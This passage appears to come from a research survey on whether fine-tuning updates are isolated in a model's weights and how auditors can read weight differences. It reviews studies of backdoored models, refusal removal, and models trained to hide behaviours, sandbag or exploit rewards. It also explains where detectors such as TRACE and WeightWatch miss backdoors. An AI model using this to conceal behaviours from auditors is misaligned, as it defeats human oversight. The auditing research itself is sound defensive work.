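Sparse training also preserved more of the model's safety, but safety remained fragile. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 93.1% to 19.1%. With sparse training in both rounds, it fell to 63.4%.

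Sparse updates still interfered with each other when they were trained separately and then merged. Merging sparse updates for instruction following and GSM8K gave a win rate of 15.1%, compared with 6.9% for dense updates and 19.0% for instruction training alone. The method chose each mask independently, so nothing kept the masks from overlapping. Panda and colleagues report that masks for different tasks overlap significantly, so training appears to select many of the same weights for different tasks when nothing prevents it.

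Later methods apply similar ideas to adapters. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) freezes one of LoRA's two matrices at random values and trains only part of the other, with a different mask for each task. *AdaDARE-γ* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) limits forgetting in models that handle both images and text by controlling which fine-tuned parameters it adds to the original model. Because both methods are designed to create separation, they show what developers could do but are weak evidence about what ordinary dense training does.

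### When overlap counts against isolation

If a behaviour has its own weights in the model, repeated runs that teach it should change many of the same weights, and runs that teach different things should overlap only about as much as expected by chance. If unrelated runs overlap as much as repeated ones, the shared weights are just those that fine-tuning tends to change, whatever it teaches. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed by RL overlapped more than chance even when the runs used different data, which counts against the idea that each behaviour has its own weights.

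Two updates can still interfere when they change different weights. Suppose a model computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the input that matters for one task is (1, 1). One update raises $w_1$ by 0.5, and another lowers $w_2$ by 0.5. They share no weights, but the second cancels the effect of the first on that input. A single update that made both changes would therefore have no effect on the output for (1, 1), even though it changes both weights.

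Whether an update interferes with a task depends on the task's inputs as well as on which weights the update changes. In a single matrix, an update has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all its input directions. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites proofs that tasks interfere very little in linear models if they are nearly orthogonal in this sense. Language models are not linear, so the proofs are only a guide to how they behave.

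### Controls for what the training data teaches

Similar updates from different data raise the question of how much an update reflects what the model learned. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each one shuffled. The optimiser settings and the number of training tokens were the same. The table gives the average stable rank as a share of the maximum, where a lower value means a more concentrated update:

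| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random matrices | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, the differences between instructions, Wikipedia and code were too small to distinguish from zero. In SmolLM2 they were distinguishable, but instructions fell between Wikipedia and code. Python files are long, so the code runs took fewer optimiser steps. When Altaf trained on more code to match the number of steps, the stable rank rose to 0.114 in Qwen and 0.042 in SmolLM2. The data and the amount of training both affect concentration, but the instruction update isn't unusual in either model.

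Training on shuffled text produced the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in one direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text except how often words occur. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions simply made frequent tokens more likely. They partly did in the later layers, but so did those of the updates from instructions and code, so this doesn't explain why the shuffled-text update was more concentrated. Concentration alone is therefore not evidence that an update encodes a distinct behaviour.

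Updates with the same concentration can still point in different directions, so Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold these directions, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_A^\top U_B \rVert^2}{16}$$

This is 1 if the two sets span the same space and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
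|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different data (instructions, Wikipedia, code) | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DPO, different seed and sample | 0.28 | – |
| DPO and DPO with half the preferences swapped | 0.27 | – |
| Instructions and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The training data influences an update's directions, particularly in SmolLM2. But updates from different data still overlap four to six times as much as random directions would, so they share some structure that isn't specific to the data.

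The DPO control is the most direct test. Altaf trained the Qwen instruction model on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that the text was the same but there was no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the control. The two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055), and their directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs.

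The comparison is less clean than it looks, for two reasons. The swapped run used exactly the same pairs as the original, while the second ordinary run used a different sample, and sharing the same text may have raised the control's overlap. The measure also ignores the sign of a direction, which matters a great deal for DPO. At the start of training, a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ contributes the gradient

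$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Swapping the answers reverses this gradient exactly, but a direction and its reverse span the same line, so the measure treats them as identical. Two models could learn opposite preferences and still have an overlap of 1. The preference may therefore lie in how far, and which way, the weights move along shared directions, or in directions weaker than the top 16.

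That would still make the preference hard to isolate by location, because deleting the shared directions would remove much more than the preference. The evidence comes from one small model that learned a fairly weak preference, so the test is worth repeating with stronger training and a measure that keeps the sign.

### Hundreds of fine-tunes in one subspace

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a small common set of directions in each layer, whatever their task. They based this conclusion on an analysis of over 1,200 models. They stacked the corresponding weights of many models, subtracted an average, and used SVD to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation.

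Across 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, 16 or fewer shared directions per layer held most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from these directions worked well, including on tasks not used to find them, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. The method also worked on full models. Five image classifiers left out of the analysis averaged 87.8% accuracy when rebuilt from 16 shared directions, down from 91.3%.

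If hundreds of unrelated updates fit into the same few directions, they can't each have separate directions of their own. But critics object that "universal" is too strong a word, because the language models and adapters in the large collections mostly started from the same pretrained model. Similarity among them is weak evidence about networks that started from different random weights. Two independently trained transformers could compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and the method doesn't align the units before comparing them. The evidence from models trained from scratch comes mainly from small collections of image networks, whose architecture already pushes them towards similar filters.

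In full models, some of the shared structure could also come from the common parent rather than from the updates. When the method looks for shared directions on only one side of a matrix, it subtracts one average per row or column, which leaves most of the parent's weights in the data. LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the change, although adapters that started from the same random matrix might resemble each other for that reason. Kaushik and colleagues say their theory doesn't prove universality. Their main theorem covers how accurately one could estimate a shared subspace, not whether a small one exists.

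Altaf's measurements also suggest a weaker version of the claim. Updates from training the same parent model on different data overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.22 in their strongest 16 directions, which is well above chance but far from a common subspace. His updates came from dense training, so their directions may vary more than those of LoRA adapters.

Two updates can be isolated from each other even if they lie in the same subspace, because they can be at right angles within it. The part that distinguishes one update from the rest may also lie outside the shared subspace. When Kaushik and colleagues froze the shared directions of an image model and trained only 10,000 coefficients, the model recognised flowers with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 98.8% after full training. Someone looking for an unusual behaviour in one model might find more in the remaining directions than in the shared ones.

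### How separate dense updates seem to be

The best evidence that updates are partly separate from the rest of the model comes from the task-specific grafts in RoBERTa and the update directions in SmolLM2. In SmolLM2, updates from the same kind of data overlapped about three to four times as much as updates from different data. These results suggest that dense training leaves some task-dependent structure, but they don't show that anyone could remove a behaviour on its own. In the tests on larger models, removing candidate safety directions also removed mathematical skill, and ordinary training on new tasks overwrote old abilities.

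A more decisive experiment would use Adam to train all the weights of a current language model on two unrelated behaviours at once. The experimenter would then learn a small graft for one behaviour, reset the graft's weights in the trained model to their pretrained values, and test both behaviours and the model's older abilities. As a control, the experimenter would reset randomly chosen weights that had moved equally far. If only the targeted behaviour disappeared, its update would be usefully isolated. If the targeted behaviour also remained, the graft would have been sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. This second outcome is more likely if dense updates are as redundant as the DARE results suggest.

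## Reading a weight difference

There is good evidence that an auditor with an exact copy of an update can detect a known kind of change, such as training to comply with harmful requests. The evidence is mixed on whether they can identify a change that nobody has described to them. There is almost no evidence that they can show that nothing changed apart from what they have already found.

### Comparing an update with updates of known origin

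Detecting a change is easiest when the auditor has examples of it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which scores how closely an SFT update resembles updates from harmful training. The auditor builds a reference bank by fine-tuning the same base model many times. Some runs train it to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics. The average update from the harmful runs is $\mu_C$, and the midpoint between the average updates of the other two groups is $\mu_N$.

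TRACE then finds the mixture of the two references that comes closest to the unknown update, and scores the harmful share of that mixture:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N \qquad\qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Neither coefficient can be negative. If the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.9$, the score is 0.25. The score should rise with the share of training data that was harmful, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful. In 760 checkpoints from four models with seven or eight billion weights, the rank correlation between the score and that share was at least 0.986.

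To test whether the score only detected training on text about harmful subjects, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, one with answers that complied and the other with answers that refused. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.988. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike Altaf's comparison of update directions, TRACE keeps the sign of a direction, which may be why it can separate compliance from refusal.

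Most of these training runs used only 100 examples each. The ordering also held in the two models that Bao and colleagues trained on 10,000 varied examples. Four to eight reference runs of each type performed nearly as well as the full bank.

TRACE detects only the kinds of change in its bank. On models with planted backdoors, which made them give toxic answers after a trigger word, its AUROC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. TRACE therefore tended to rank the backdoored models as less harmful than the comparison models. Adding backdoored updates to the bank raised the AUROC to 0.721.

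The formula also fails to measure how much of the update the two references explain. Suppose an update consists of 0.01 times $\mu_C$ and a much larger part at right angles to both references. The best fit is $\gamma_C = 0.01$ and $\gamma_N = 0$, so the score is 1, although nearly all of the update is unexplained. Reporting the size of the unexplained part would warn the auditor. This matters especially for RL updates, because Bao and colleagues tested only SFT.

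*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to classify LoRA adapters and predict their performance from the weights alone. Different pairs of matrices can store the same update, since $BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $M$. W2T therefore converts every adapter to a standard form first, so that the network doesn't learn from arbitrary differences in storage.

Another audit, *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026), combines two signals to detect released models whose refusals someone has removed. The first is the share of an update's energy in its strongest direction, averaged over matrices. The second is how much the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, differ between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with the base model. Together, the signals separated 57 models without refusals from 37 ordinary variants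 with an AUROC of 0.95, versus 0.90 and 0.84 separately.

An auditor can't tell from the weight signal alone whether a concentrated edit removed refusals, strengthened them, or did something else. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the original base model.

### Following the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, try to do without examples of the change. Their method, WeightWatch, assumes that the strongest directions of an update correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced:

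1. Subtract the base model, and apply SVD to the differences in two matrices per layer: the attention block's output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges.

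If a new input comes from the same source as the previous $n-1$, each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity to a given direction. The new input therefore has a $1/n$ chance of exceeding the previous range and the same chance of falling below it. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were lower, partly because the same input can fall outside the range for several directions.

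| Change | Training | Answers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, four types | LoRA | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor with several alternative triggers | LoRA | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, two types | Full | 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor with several alternative triggers | Full | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor | RL with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned facts about Harry Potter | SFT | 91.0% | 1.8% |
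| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Redirected activations | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | Redirected activations | 95.4% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report medians of 100% for backdoor use and 91.0% for queries on unlearned content. The second median covers only three models, and each group includes one weak result that its median does not show. They attribute the weak backdoor result to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that also appeared in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rare triggers, the share of flagged answers rose only to 69.7%, but the new model was partly incoherent, so the cause remains unclear.

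WeightWatch detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it. If the trigger appears among the conversations used to set the normal ranges, the method will treat it as normal. A flag also doesn't show what the model has learned, so identifying the change takes another step.

For that step, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model labelled each direction by summarising the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. Emoji appeared in the labels of 26 directions in Qwen, but only one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels therefore reflected a real tendency in Qwen, but the number of directions did not predict the difference between OLMo and Llama.

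All three models had directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of its examples contain such prompts. Political content was more common, at 1.7 to 3.7% of the same data, but no direction had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method could also have missed a change. Only testing OLMo's political answers before and after training would show which explanation is correct.

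The analysis of released models would be more convincing if it had included random directions for comparison. Some conversations will fall at the extremes of any direction, and a language model can usually find something they share. "Multilingual" appeared in the labels of 47 to 67% of directions in all three models, which may reflect the conversations as much as the fine-tuning. Altaf also found that updates from unrelated data share strong directions, which is another reason for caution.

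Bao and colleagues found that WeightWatch's directions hardly separated compliance training from refusal training, with an AUROC of 0.566, but they applied WeightWatch to the query and value matrices, which it doesn't normally use.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Diff Interpretation Tuning is the method that Goel and colleagues used to recover their hidden topics. It trains one LoRA adapter $A$ to make each updated model $M_i$ give its known description $y_i$ in answer to a question $q$:

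$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

$M_i \oplus A$ is the updated model with the adapter attached. The adapter runs inside the updated model and learns to turn the effects of the update into an answer, without ever receiving the update as a list of numbers.

Goel and colleagues tested the adapter on 100 of their hidden-topic updates held out of its training. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the updated model directly what topic it had learned and 1.38 for having another model guess the topic from 20 ordinary answers. The adapter did about as well as a guesser given the secret code and 20 answers that used it.

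The adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates, but it also worked on LoRA updates of higher rank. On updates to all the weights, it did well for Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B, though still better than the baselines. An update can therefore be readable even if its rank is high. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the secret code, scoring at least 4.58.

An adapter trained on one kind of change failed on another. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to give the headline behind a set of invented news stories. In Qwen3-4B, it scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. A third adapter, trained to report the secret trigger code, got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a trigger may be inherently harder than recovering the behaviour, since a model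 may be able to recognise a trigger without storing it in readable form, as a program can with a password.

These failures are dangerous because a wrong description can sound as confident as a right one. Every update in the topic adapter's training had a topic to report, so nothing taught it to answer that it had found none. One way to check whether a description depends on the update is to give the reader the wrong update. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, did this with adapters made from "skills", documents that instruct a model how to handle a type of task. They measured how many of each document's key instructions a reader could recover:

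| Reader | Correct adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads the weights as data, with text hints | 20.9–22.7% | 22.5–23.1% |
| Writer given words and instructions looked up from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Writer trained on top of the running adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| The same, with text hints | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The network in the first row did just as well when given the wrong weights, so it had learned to ignore the weights and probably wrote from the hints. Without the wrong-weights control, its documents would have looked like successful readings. Even for the writers that ran the adapter, the original document did not support 39% of what they wrote.

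Those writers also had the advantage that training had stored the document's text in these adapters. When an adapter had learned only to behave as the document instructed, which is more common in practice, trained writers recovered 1 to 2% of the instructions.

In the same experiments, detecting a change was much easier than describing it. A network given only the weights matched all 37 test adapters to the right documents from a list of 237, but a model trained to write from the weights recovered only about one bit of each document's content.

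*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended Diff Interpretation Tuning to a 70B Llama model and a wider range of behaviours, and added a round of DPO that favours accurate reports over invented ones. The main test used 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained to deny it. An AI agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which guess was correct.

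False reports remained common. Two of the models had learned to underperform on purpose, and the adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about them, compared with 15.8% of its answers about models without the behaviour. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor needs to know the rate of such reports for comparable models to interpret it. Another model had learned 52 related habits for exploiting a reward system, and the adapter identified 16 of them but never the aim behind them. Larger models might do better, since accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7% in a 0.6B Qwen model to 77.3% in a 14B one.

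### Reading an update through its effects

Instead of analysing $\Delta W$ itself, researchers can run both models on the same text and compare what happens inside them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

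$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over passages of } \big(h^{\text{after}}_j - h^{\text{before}}_j\big)$$

They then found the words this difference makes more likely, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. For a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

An AI agent with these clues identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, while an agent that could only send up to 50 prompts to both models did so for 39%. The first agent also got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

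The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If all the training examples are about baking, a constant push towards baking makes them easier to predict. Undoing the change along this direction made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar tool that turns activation differences into sentences. The tool named the secret word in most models trained to hide one. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens, again on unrelated text. It separated two topics that one model had learned together.

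*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the token probabilities of RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of the base model at every token of the RL-trained models' solutions. The probabilities were nearly the same at over 98% of positions for a model trained with GRPO and over 83% for one trained with DAPO. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

To test whether the few differences matter, the researchers had one model write answers and substituted the other model's tokens where the two disagreed strongly. Substituting about 38 GRPO tokens per answer, or 4% of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy on AIME24 from 8% to 25%, matching the GRPO model. In the reverse test, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the GRPO model's accuracy to the base model's level.

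Huang, Meng and colleagues went further by using the sign of the change. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), they compute

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{token})$$

When RL lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the token's log probability changes by −0.69. Using the RL model's choice in place of the base model's wherever this change was strongly negative matched the RL model's accuracy with about 10% of tokens replaced. Selecting positions by the size of the change, ignoring its sign, required more replacements.

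Changes at only a few token positions don't imply that only a few weights changed. A dense, full-rank update could leave most tokens the same, because much of a worked solution is predictable and both models give nearly all their probability to the same next token. Comparing tokens shows an auditor where behaviour changed on the chosen text, but not which part of $\Delta W$ caused the change.

### From planted behaviours to broad post-training

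Most of these successes involve a single behaviour that researchers planted, and there is direct evidence that such tests are too easy. When Minder and colleagues mixed one unrelated text into the training data for every relevant one, their agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Even one unrelated text per ten relevant ones weakened the traces substantially. Mixing also sometimes made the model learn the planted facts less well, which could explain part of the decline. But broad chat training, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant, left few or no detectable traces.

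Planted behaviours can be hard to find too. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used two methods to compare a Gemma model with a version trained to assume that the user is female. Both methods reported real differences, but these were side effects, and neither found the assumption. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations.

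Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used more realistic updates: 213 public fine-tunes, most made for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured whether each had become safer or riskier than its base model in 13 categories. Adapters trained to report these shifts also worked on models and categories they hadn't been trained on. This is encouraging for detecting side effects, but the researchers chose the categories, so the result doesn't show that an adapter could identify a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

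The best evidence that inspecting $\Delta W$ can identify unknown changes after broad post-training is still WeightWatch's analysis of released models, particularly of Qwen's emoji habit. It shows that the method can lead to a discovery that the model's behaviour then confirms, but it doesn't show how many changes the method misses.

Methods that read the weights remain largely untested on updates from ordinary RL. The small size of these updates could make them easier or harder to read. Many of the weaker directions could be rounding error, so it makes sense to start with the strongest few and treat the rest with suspicion.

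### Ruling out other changes

None of these methods can show that an update contains nothing beyond what they detect. WeightWatch monitors only 20 directions per matrix, TRACE did not detect backdoors until its bank included some, and the introspection adapter did not detect 36 of 52 habits.

Testing a model's behaviour gives a limited guarantee. If an unwanted behaviour never appears in answers to $n$ independent prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 10,000 answers without the behaviour, this upper bound is 0.03%. The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret code.

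The weights themselves provide a guarantee that covers every input $x$ to a matrix:

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert \le \sigma_1 \lVert x \rVert$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the update's largest singular value, and the inequality limits how far the output can move. It doesn't measure the effect of that movement, which later layers can amplify. A tiny movement can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and in *Sparse but Critical* a few dozen different token choices were enough to triple accuracy.

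An auditor can still check whether a description is incomplete. If the description identifies particular directions, the auditor can remove them from the update and test what remains. Any new behaviour that is still present needs further explanation. A developer could also plant several rare behaviours in a broad post-training run and count how many the auditors find without being told about them. If they found only half, finding nothing in the next model would be weak evidence that nothing was there.
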